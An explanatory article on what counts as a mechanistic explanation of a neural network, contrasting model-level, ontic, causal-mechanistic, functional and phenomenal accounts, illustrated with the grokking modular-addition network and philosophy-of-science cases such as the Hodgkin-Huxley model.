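# Model-level, ontic and causal-mechanistic explanations of neural networks, and how they differ from functional and phenomenal ones

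## What does it mean to explain a neural network, and what kinds of explanation are there?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that an automatic training process has adjusted, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Neural networks recognise images, play Go and generate the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside a trained network to explain how it produces its outputs.

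Researchers make many kinds of statement about neural networks, such as that an internal value rises whenever a text mentions a dog, that a model does badly at long sums, or that some component is there to copy names. Some of these statements explain how the network works, while others describe its behaviour or assign a purpose to a part of it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) proposed a definition that separates them, under which an explanation of a network counts as mechanistic if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

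### Weights, activations and outputs

A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, and the network passes these lists through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing any negative result with zero. If a unit in the layer receives the inputs 2 and 3 and has the weights 4 and −1, it computes 4 × 2 − 1 × 3 and passes on 5. With the weights 1 and −1, it would compute −1 and pass on 0. An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes internally. After training, the weights stay the same, while the activations change with every input.

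Most current language models are transformers. In this design, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, each position in the text has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and adds its own result back to it. If *h* stands for the stream as it enters a layer, the layer performs two additions:

*h′* = *h* + Attn(*h*)

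*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

Attn stands for attention, which moves information from one position in the text to another. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the numbers at a single position by the multiply, add and cut-off routine described above. Because each component only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the original input plus everything the components have added so far. Researchers can therefore ask how much each component contributed.

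After the last layer, the network turns the stream into an output distribution, which gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For the text "The capital of France is", a model might give 0.9 to "Paris" and spread the remaining 0.1 over thousands of other tokens. Software outside the network then picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

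Researchers hope to find features and circuits between a network's input and output. A feature is a variable that the network is thought to compute with. Single units often respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers look for features in patterns spread across many activations. "Feature" can also mean the thing in the input that such a pattern stands for, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) trace this second use to a confusion. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers credit with a particular task. They test such a claim with an intervention, in which they change an internal value and observe the effect on the output.

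### Complete knowledge without understanding

Anyone who has a network's files can read every weight, compute every activation and repeat any experiment exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to being a physicist who could see every particle and move each atom at will. Yet this access has not brought understanding. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code, which people understand well, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Training then produces millions of weights. They wrote that nobody could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog or selects one Go move over another, except by pointing at the weights and the arithmetic.

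A list of every multiplication and addition a network performed is always a complete answer to why it gave a certain output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and observe that it amounts to a formal proof that the network yields this output for this input. It is also close to useless, because the list is far too long to take in and a reader who worked through it would still not know what the network would do with a different input.

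An explanation therefore has to leave out some detail. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) describes a trade-off in which the most faithful explanation is a full description that no one can understand, and every simplification makes it clearer but less accurate. The paper borrows a formula from the philosopher Anders Søgaard, who proposed minimising a weighted sum of the simplified account's size and its discrepancy from the original model. The right weights depend on the use. For example, a researcher debugging a model needs more detail than a user deciding whether to trust one prediction. Shortness alone is also not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

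All this assumes that a short and reasonably accurate account exists, which Lillicrap and Kording doubted. They pointed out that tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses, whereas nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. They also noted that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that even the compressed versions were unreadable. They advised studying how networks learn instead of what they have learned.

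Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful. They argue that a network that handles new inputs well must have learned regularities in its training data, and that regularities make compression possible. Their view has some support, since researchers have found algorithms in some networks, which shows that readable accounts exist for some networks and some tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conjecture, without giving an argument, that people could understand most of what matters in any network that handles new inputs well.

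### Explanations as answers to "why" questions

Philosophers of science commonly treat an explanation as an answer to a "why" question. For a neural network, the question may be about a single output or about the network's behaviour over a range of inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi care most about generalisation, or why a network responds as it does to inputs that were not in its training data.

One question can have several good answers of different kinds. Schuster and Boge give the example of asking why there is a rainbow in the sky. One answer is that it follows from the laws of optics, given the state of the atmosphere. Another is that raindrops bend the sunlight passing through them. Both are correct, but only the second describes the events that make up the rainbow.

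The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave the law-based kind its classic form in 1948. On their account, to explain something is to deduce it from general laws and the particular circumstances. A well-known difficulty is that a deduction can run from effect to cause. Trigonometry gives the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole and the angle of the sun, but it also gives the height of the pole from the length of the shadow and the same angle, and no one would say that the pole is ten metres tall because of its shadow. Difficulties like this one led philosophers to look for other accounts of explanation, including causal ones.

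### The four requirements

Ayonrinde and Jaburi published their definition in October 2025 in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society. It draws on this philosophical literature and gives each requirement a contrast:

- A model-level explanation accounts for why the network itself gives the output distribution it gives. An account of a whole chatbot or agent, including the software that picks tokens, runs searches or combines several models, is a system-level explanation and does not qualify.
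- An ontic explanation names things that really exist in the network. This excludes purely epistemic explanations, which help someone understand or predict by means of idealisations that may correspond to nothing in the model. (Philosophers also use "ontic" in another sense.)
- A causal-mechanistic explanation names the relevant parts, their organisation and the steps by which they produce the result, with no gap between cause and effect. A correlation, a purpose or a general law does not meet this requirement on its own.
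- A falsifiable explanation yields predictions that a test could show to be wrong. This rules out an account that would fit whatever the network did.

The original paper discusses falsifiability less than the other three. The description here comes from a companion work, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), which takes the idea from the philosopher Karl Popper.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the ontic and causal-mechanistic requirements as necessary to what researchers in the field do, but they call the model-level requirement a historical contingency. The field happened to settle on methods for studying networks, and someone could study whole systems in a similar way.

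The definition also determines only whether an explanation is of the right type, and an explanation of the right type can still be poor. *Evaluating Explanations* treats quality separately and lists merits that include simplicity and appeal to general laws. This is consistent with the definition, which sets laws aside, because a law cannot replace a mechanism, but an explanation that already describes a mechanism is better if it also connects with a law. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "law" to mean a general statement that is true and not true by accident. For example, "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law, whereas "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" could be true, but only by coincidence.

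### Kinds of explanation and everyday examples

The table lists the kinds of explanation that matter for neural networks. An explanation can belong to more than one row, because some rows concern its form, others its scope, and others whether the things it names are real.

| Kind of explanation | Question it answers | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-mechanistic | Which parts produce this, and by what steps? | Heat makes the atoms in a metal rod vibrate harder, so they sit further apart on average and the rod gets longer. |
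| Nomological | Which general law covers this case? | The rod gets longer because all metals expand when heated. |
| Statistical-relevance | Which factor changes the probability of this? | Ice cream sales run higher on days with more shark attacks. |
| Functional (telic, if by purpose alone) | What is this for, or what role does it play? | The heart exists to pump blood. |
| Phenomenal | What does this do, and what will it do next? | A tide table lists the hours of high water. |
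| Ontic | What real things account for this? | The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten. |
| Epistemic, not ontic | What picture makes this easier to understand or predict? | The aether pushed a bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk. |
| Model-level | Why does this one component behave as it does? | The engine is weak because one cylinder does not fire. |
| System-level | Why does the whole behave as it does? | The car is slow because of its engine, its load and its driver. |

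The examples of the rod, the ice cream, the heart, the cube and the pen come from Ayonrinde and Jaburi. In their ice cream example, a reported shark attack lets us forecast above-average ice cream sales with 85% confidence. A factor X is statistically relevant to a result Y if the probability of Y given X differs from the overall probability of Y, or P(Y | X) ≠ P(Y), whether or not X causes Y.

The term "phenomenal" comes from the philosophy of neuroscience and does not refer here to conscious experience. Williams and colleagues attribute it to David Kaplan and Carl Craver, who in 2011 distinguished models that capture a system's causal structure from models that only describe what the system does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not use "phenomenal" as a contrast term, but they make a related point. They compare a network that people know only by its inputs and outputs to an oracle, whose record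 may give grounds for belief but never gives a reason for any particular prophecy.

An explanation can meet one of the four requirements and fail another. The story of the pen goes step by step from cause to effect, so it has the form of a causal-mechanistic explanation, but it fails the ontic requirement because there is no aether. Explaining the tungsten cube's weight by saying "it consists of tungsten" meets the ontic requirement, since tungsten atoms are real, but it isn't causal-mechanistic because it leaves out every step between the atoms and the weight that a hand feels.

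The shark example fails only as a causal account. Sharks and ice cream both exist, and a season's sales figures could refute the forecast, so the statement is about real things and is falsifiable. But hot weather probably brings people to both the beach and the ice cream stall, in which case closing the stalls would not protect swimmers. An explanation can likewise fail only the model-level requirement. An engineer might correctly describe, in full causal detail, how a chatbot sends a query to a search engine and pastes the result into its next prompt. That description could meet the other three requirements, but it would concern the system around the network.

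Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not consider an explanation worse for falling outside the definition of "mechanistic". They expect other kinds of interpretability research to be useful in practice, and object only to calling that research mechanistic.

### The word "mechanistic"

Researchers have used "mechanistic" much more loosely than this. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) identify four meanings. The narrow technical sense covers research that discovers causal mechanisms inside the network, at the level of its intermediate values. The broad technical sense covers any research that describes a network's internals, whether or not the researchers make a causal claim. The other two meanings are cultural. "Mechanistic interpretability" can refer to the work of a particular community, which formed largely around concerns about AI safety and published for years on blogs and forums, or to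 AI interpretability as a whole.

Some of the confusion comes from the history of the term "mechanistic interpretability". Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced it in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. The contrast made sense for image models, but the technical boundary blurred when the community moved on to language models, because other researchers had been studying the internals of those models under other names since about 2016. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a popular 2022 guide in which Neel Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic but classed a well-known paper that used it as non-mechanistic. Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a network into another.

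Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe a stricter usage, which requires a complete causal pathway from input to output. An account of induction heads, for example, covers only part of this pathway. Induction heads are attention components that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by looking back to an earlier "A" and then to the token that followed it. The account does not explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern, or how it gets from the earlier "B" to its final prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition is close to this strict usage because it requires a causal chain without gaps.

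Their proposal has not ended the disagreement. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field still lacks a shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Barez and colleagues require an analysis to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims with interventions. Suppose researchers find a pattern in a model's activations and show that the model refuses more requests when they strengthen it. This result meets both of Barez and colleagues' criteria, although they consider it a much weaker finding than identifying a mechanism. It does not yet meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, because the steps from the request to the pattern, and from the pattern to the refusal, are still missing.

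## What does each kind of explanation say about one small network?

The kinds of explanation are easiest to tell apart on a network whose workings are already understood. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network adds two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 50 + 71 gives 8, because 121 is 8 more than 113.

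The network is a one-layer transformer. It reads three tokens (the number *a*, the number *b* and an equals sign) and gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, or logit, which it converts into a probability. The layer has four attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention operation, and an MLP with 512 units. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, about 3,800, and kept the rest for testing. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training questions, and included weight decay, a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero.

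### Behaviour, purpose and statistics

A phenomenal account of this network starts with its accuracy. Early in training, the network answers all the training questions correctly but does badly on questions it hasn't seen, so it has memorised its examples without learning to add. Its accuracy on the unseen questions stays low until around 10,000 epochs, then climbs to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking". Nanda and colleagues saw it from all five random starting points they tried.

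The phenomenal account of the finished network is that, given *a* and *b*, it outputs (*a* + *b*) mod 113. This predicts the network's answers almost perfectly, but it would describe a pocket calculator or a printed table of sums just as well.

The functional account is that the network is an adder. This explains why anyone trained it and which outputs count as mistakes. But an account based on purpose alone is the same at epoch 1,400, when the network has only memorised its training examples, as at epoch 14,000, when it can add. Functional accounts of single parts can be more informative. Nanda and colleagues concluded that two of the four attention heads are there to amplify the signals representing the input numbers, and speculated that the network needs this because weight decay keeps those signals small. They inferred the heads' purpose from their mechanism, by working out what the two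 heads compute.

A statistical account describes patterns in the activations. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, and found waves throughout the network. A wave of frequency *k* completes *k* cycles as the input number runs from 0 to 113. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were sizeable in the network's embedding, the table that turns each input number into a list of 128 numbers. The first MLP unit rose and fell with frequency 42, and one attention head with frequency 35. For 433 of the 512 MLP units, a formula using waves of a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the unit's activation.

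Someone with these statistics could predict many activations from the inputs but would not know which patterns the network uses. This matters here because six frequencies are equally visible in the embedding, but only five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) play a significant part later in the network.

### The mechanism, step by step

The causal-mechanistic account says how the network gets from *a* and *b* to its scores. Write *w* for 2π*k*/113, where *k* is one of the five key frequencies. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network carries out four steps:

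1. The embedding turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and *b* into cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*). This places each number at a point on a circle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, following two identities from school trigonometry: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
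3. For every candidate answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*).
4. The network adds up the results for the five frequencies, which gives the score for *c*.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. This happens at every frequency when *c* equals *a* + *b* modulo 113, so the right answer gets the highest score.

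Step 2 requires multiplication, which is hard for a network that mostly adds. Nanda and colleagues traced some of the multiplication to the attention heads. At the equals sign, each head divides its attention between *a* and *b*, and the share that goes to *a* is close to one half plus a wave in *a* minus the same wave in *b*. The head then multiplies each share by waves that carry information about the corresponding number, which gives the kind of product that the identities need.

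A clock face makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Take 10 + 3 modulo 12 with a single frequency, so that each hour is worth 30°. The number 10 sits at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866, and 3 sits at 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The identities give

cos(sum) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

sin(sum) = (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1 on the clock. The score for the answer 1 is 0.866 × 0.866 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The score for 2 is 0.866 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.866 = 0.866, and the score for 7, on the opposite side of the clock, is −1.

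The right answer wins, but not by much, and with 113 numbers on the circle the closest wrong answer would score 0.998. This is why the network needs several frequencies. A wrong answer that does well at one frequency usually does badly at another, as the following values of cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) show:

| Error in the answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
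| 0 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

For 50 + 71, the correct answer is 8, so 16 is wrong by 8. Frequency 14 alone gives 16 almost the same score as 8, but frequency 35 gives it a much lower one. The table weights the five frequencies equally, whereas the trained network weights them somewhat unequally.

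### Testing the mechanism

Nanda and colleagues tested this account with ablations, which delete or replace part of a computation, and recorded the effect on the network's loss, a measure of error. The loss is near zero when the network gives the right answer a probability close to 1, and about 4.73 when it guesses uniformly among 113 answers.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
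| Replace 433 MLP units with their wave formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten patterns of MLP activity for the key frequencies | 0.00000012 |
| Delete those ten patterns and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Delete everything from the scores except the key frequencies | 0.00000007 |

The ten patterns are a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The network does worse than guessing without them, but removing everything else slightly improves it, presumably because the rest is noise left over from training. Nanda and colleagues also checked four other training runs. These networks used different frequencies, only three or four each, but they also failed without their key frequencies and improved without the others.

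These results go beyond the statistics because they show which patterns the output depends on. The account also fits the definition that Ayonrinde and Jaburi later proposed, because it concerns the network's own scores, names weights and activations that anyone can inspect, runs from input to output, and could have been refuted by the ablations. It is still an approximation, since the sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores and 79 of the MLP units do not fit a single-frequency formula well. The ablations test the later steps more thoroughly than they test how the network multiplies in step 2, and they are less demanding than causal abstraction, the formal test of a causal account.

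### Following the mechanism through training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network, and they defined two progress measures. "Restricted loss" is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the scores, and it shows how well the wave mechanism works by itself. "Excluded loss" is the loss on the training questions when only the key frequencies are removed, and it shows how well the network can answer from memory.

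The measures divided training into three phases. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training questions and did not use the key frequencies. From 1,400 to 9,400, its ordinary loss barely changed on training or unseen questions, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the wave mechanism formed and gradually replaced memorisation. From 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution, and performance on unseen questions jumped only then. The mechanism had been growing for 8,000 epochs before this jump, which the accuracy curve alone does not show.

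Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the most complete demonstration of this technique so far. They also point out that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

### Circuit efficiency

The progress measures show when the wave mechanism replaced memorisation but do not fully explain why. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the replacement happens because two families of circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises, can both answer the training questions but differ in efficiency. A more efficient circuit produces equally large scores with smaller weights.

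Training with weight decay minimises a sum of two terms:

total loss = error on the training questions + *α* × ½‖*θ*‖²

Here ‖*θ*‖ is the overall size of the weights and *α* sets the strength of the decay. Once a network answers every training question correctly, training can still reduce the first term by making the network's scores larger, and so more confident, but this requires larger weights, which increase the second term. An efficient circuit produces larger scores with weights of the same overall size. Training therefore strengthens the efficient circuit and weakens the less efficient one, even though both already give the right answers.

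On this account, grokking needs three conditions: one circuit generalises and the other does not, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and the network learns it more slowly. Varma and colleagues built a simple simulation with two look-up tables in place of the circuits. With all three conditions, the simulation grokked. When they made the generalising table less efficient, performance on unseen questions never improved. When the simulation learned both tables at the same speed, performance improved without a delay.

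The theory also made predictions about the amount of training data. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it should become less efficient as the data grow, whereas a circuit that really adds can handle new examples as it is. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues tested four predictions, mainly on addition modulo 113:

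- **Efficiency.** Networks that could only memorise, because their training answers were random, needed larger weights for the same scores as the dataset grew. Networks that generalised did not.
- **Ungrokking.** The researchers trained a network on all the questions, until it had learned to add, and then continued with only a small subset. Below a certain subset size, its accuracy on the other questions collapsed to nearly zero. The network had gone back to memorising, although it had seen no new examples.
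- **Weight decay.** The theory implies that the critical size depends on the relative efficiency of the circuits and not on how strong the decay is. The collapse came at almost the same subset size for every strength they tried.
- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits and improve late but only partway. At least 6 of 200 training runs clearly did this, and one of them reached 83% accuracy.

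Semi-grokking is weaker evidence than the other three results, because the theory allowed for it but did not strictly imply it. The ungrokking results are stronger because, as far as Varma and colleagues knew, no one had reported the effect before, and they repeated it on further tasks. The theory is still incomplete, since other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay, although it is then slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suspect that some other effect, such as a tendency of the training method, can also favour the generalising circuit.

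### Is circuit efficiency a non-ontic explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this work as their example of a non-ontic explanation. Their only argument is that it "can be seen as" one because of its "hypothesised efficiency metric".

Their view has some support, because efficiency is not a part of the network and no weight or activation stores it. Varma and colleagues also use "circuit" loosely and never identify the components of the memorising circuit. They measured its efficiency in networks that could only memorise, and assumed that all the weights in those networks served memorisation. In an ordinary network partway through training, the division of the weights between two circuits is inferred.

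Efficiency is a relation between two measurable quantities, the size of the scores and the size of the weights. Like a car's fuel economy, it is not a part of the system, but it is hardly a fiction like the aether. Nanda and colleagues had already found one of the two circuits, which gives it independent support. The theory also predicted something new. In an appendix, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the reality of features with the "no miracles" argument, which holds that a theory's success with new predictions would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. The same argument counts in favour of efficiency, which is awkward for them.

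The objection that the theory is "non-ontic" therefore seems wrong, at least where researchers have measured efficiency directly. The theory falls outside the definition of a mechanistic explanation for two other reasons. First, it has causal gaps. Varma and colleagues' account depends on generalising circuits developing more slowly, but they list the reason for this as an open question. Second, it explains why training replaces one kind of network with another, whereas a model-level explanation has to explain why a trained network gives the scores it gives, which is mainly what Nanda and colleagues did.

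*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* makes a similar distinction. It compares mechanistic interpretability to biology and a future theory of training to physics, and expects that theory to deal mostly with coarse totals and averages. Efficiency and dataset size are such quantities. The two kinds of work can support each other. For example, Varma and colleagues used the wave mechanism to check that their generalising networks really had generalised.

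### Different algorithms behind the same behaviour

Two networks can add equally well in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had attention fixed at the same value for every token, which rules out the multiplication described above. Both kinds learned to add perfectly. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the first kind used the mechanism Nanda and colleagues had found, now named the Clock, and that the second used a new one, named the Pizza.

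The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes their midpoint. On a clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre at 15°. The midpoints of 11 and 2 and of 0 and 1 lie on the same line, because all three pairs add up to 1 on the clock. Each possible answer has its own line, and doubling this line's angle gives 30°, the position of 1. The network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Absolute values are easy to build from units that replace negative results with zero, so the method doesn't need to multiply inputs.

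The weakness of the method is pairs on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. A Pizza network's score for a correct answer therefore contains an extra factor:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

The extra factor is zero for exactly opposite pairs, and networks compensate by using several circles at once. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. They then gradually varied the strength of attention and found a sharp switch from one algorithm to the other. Many networks used neither algorithm; only 34% of their single-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues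 left most of the other arrangements unexplained.

The description "this network is an adder" is equally true of all these networks, and so is a phenomenal account that records only the chosen answer. A phenomenal account that records the scores can distinguish them, because a Pizza network's confidence is lower for some pairs than for others. A model-level explanation has to explain the output distribution, which differs between these networks even though their answers are the same.

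### Research since 2023

Later work has cast doubt on the contrast between Clock and Pizza. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that both are versions of one general method, which also covers networks without attention. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that the sets have in common. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 can only be 10. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the researchers confirmed this for moduli of very different sizes. (There is a related dispute about networks that learn other group operations, such as combining permutations.)

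In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further and concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They compared hundreds of trained networks by examining the values entering the MLP units. In a Clock network, attention should already have combined *a* and *b* into a point on the edge of a circle. Instead, the points filled a disc, as they would if the network had added the two positions, even in the trained Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Networks with ordinary attention also looked almost the same as those with fixed attention.

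If this is right, the multiplication in step 2 happens mainly in the MLP rather than in the attention heads. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used modulus 59 and different training settings, so they did not re-examine the original network. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that attention is unnecessary in principle. In the proof, each unit adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b*, each shifted by a random amount, and replaces negative results with zero. It then adds to the score of each answer *c* in proportion to a wave in *c*, shifted by the sum of the two random amounts. As the number of units grows, the probability that the right answer scores highest approaches 1.

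The rest of the 2023 account has held up better. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement of numbers as a robust finding across studies of modular addition. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports that waves also appear under an alternative to ordinary training. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports units that each specialise in one frequency on a generalised version of the task. But the waves need not be smooth. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks built from square waves, which jump between two values, also reach perfect accuracy as they grow wider.

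Whether two of these networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues compare the situation to two programmers implementing a standard search procedure with different data structures. The networks' general method explains why so many of them get the sums right with so few frequencies, but not why a particular network is less confident about numbers on opposite sides of a circle. Explaining that requires describing how that network combines its waves.

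## Can a description of behaviour or purpose explain how a model works?

Networks can add by different methods, so the statement "this network adds" does not identify the method a particular network uses. Philosophers of science have long debated the same problem in physics and neuroscience, where researchers often have an equation that predicts what a system will do but does not show how the system does it. The debate matters for AI because most of what people know about large models comes from watching their behaviour or knowing what their developers built them for.

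### Prediction without explanation

A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it. The drop in air pressure that comes with the storm also moves the needle, so holding the needle still would not keep the rain away. The entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science discusses this example alongside the ideal gas law, which fails for a different reason:

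*PV* = *nRT*

Here *P*, *V* and *T* are the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, *n* is the amount of gas and *R* is a constant. If someone heats a gas from 300 to 330 kelvin at constant pressure, the law correctly predicts that its volume will grow by 10%. The law is about the gas itself, whereas the barometer is a separate device that responds to the same weather. But the law only gives a general description of how heated gases expand. An explanation of why they expand has to mention the molecules, which move faster in a hotter gas and hit the walls of the container harder.

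Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, gives more examples. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicts where the planets will appear in the sky, but nobody now thinks it explains why they move. Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen emits, in nanometres, as 364.56 × *n*²/(*n*² − 4). For *n* = 3 the result is 656, hydrogen's red line, but the formula does not explain why hydrogen emits light of that colour. Craver concludes that a phenomenal model can be accurate in great detail without explaining anything.

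Craver gives a practical reply to the objection that Ptolemy's model does explain the planets' motion and that he is only stipulating what "explain" means. A model of the mechanism lets us answer more questions about what would happen if things were different, and gives us more control. He cites experiments in which Daniel Povinelli put a peanut in a clear tube with a small trap in its floor. Three of seven chimpanzees learned to push the peanut out safely by inserting a stick at the end farther from it. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap no longer mattered, they still chose the farther end. They seem to have learned a rule that worked without learning why it worked.

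Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, accepts most of this but distinguishes understanding from control. Physicists can explain how fusion in stars produces neutrinos, although they cannot manipulate the stars. He also points out that phenomenal models answer some "what if" questions, so the difference between describing and explaining is partly one of degree.

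### The mapping requirement and the nerve impulse

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this distinction into a test for models of the brain. To do more than redescribe its subject, a model must have variables that correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between those variables must correspond to causal relations between the components. Ross (2015) quotes the test in full in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*.

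The most disputed case is a model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 and that helped to win them a Nobel Prize. A nerve cell at rest has a voltage of roughly −65 millivolts across its membrane. When the cell fires, sodium ions rush in and the voltage shoots up to about +35 millivolts, then potassium ions flow out and it falls again. Hodgkin and Huxley treated the total current as the sum of four currents: one that charges the membrane, one each for potassium and sodium, and a small leak of other ions. The potassium current is

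potassium current = *G* × *n*⁴ × (*V* − *E*)

*G* is the membrane's maximum conductance for potassium, where conductance is how easily the ions can pass. *V* is the voltage, and *E* is the voltage at which potassium would have no net flow. *n* moves between 0 and 1 as the voltage changes. When *n* is 0.5 the conductance is 6% of its maximum, and when *n* is 0.9 it is 66%. The sodium current has the same form, with *m*³*h* in place of *n*⁴.

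Hodgkin and Huxley chose *n*, *m* and *h* to fit their measurements. They suggested that *n* might be the probability that each of four particles in the membrane had moved into place. But they warned that the success of the equations was no evidence for this, and that very different equations might have done equally well. Craver therefore regards this part of the model as phenomenal, meaning that it describes how the conductances change without showing why. Researchers learned why later, when they isolated the ion channels, proteins that open and close to let ions through.

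Levy (2014), in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, points out that Hodgkin and Huxley followed their warning with the bolder claim that changes in the membrane's permeability are "a sufficient explanation" of a wide range of phenomena. On Levy's reading, they deliberately left out molecular details to show how the behaviour of a whole cell results from very many small events. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, likewise argues that the model is causal and, in an important sense, explanatory.

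The two sides mostly answer different questions. Hodgkin and Huxley's model explains why the voltage rises and falls, because it identifies real currents, which they could manipulate separately, and shows how these produce the spike. For why the conductances change as they do, it offers only fitted curves. Craver himself grants that the equations explain a good deal when combined with knowledge of membranes and channels. A single model can therefore be mechanistic about one thing and phenomenal about another. An interpretability researcher who traces a signal through five components of a network, but replaces one of them with a formula fitted to its outputs, has explained the signal's route and only described the replaced component.

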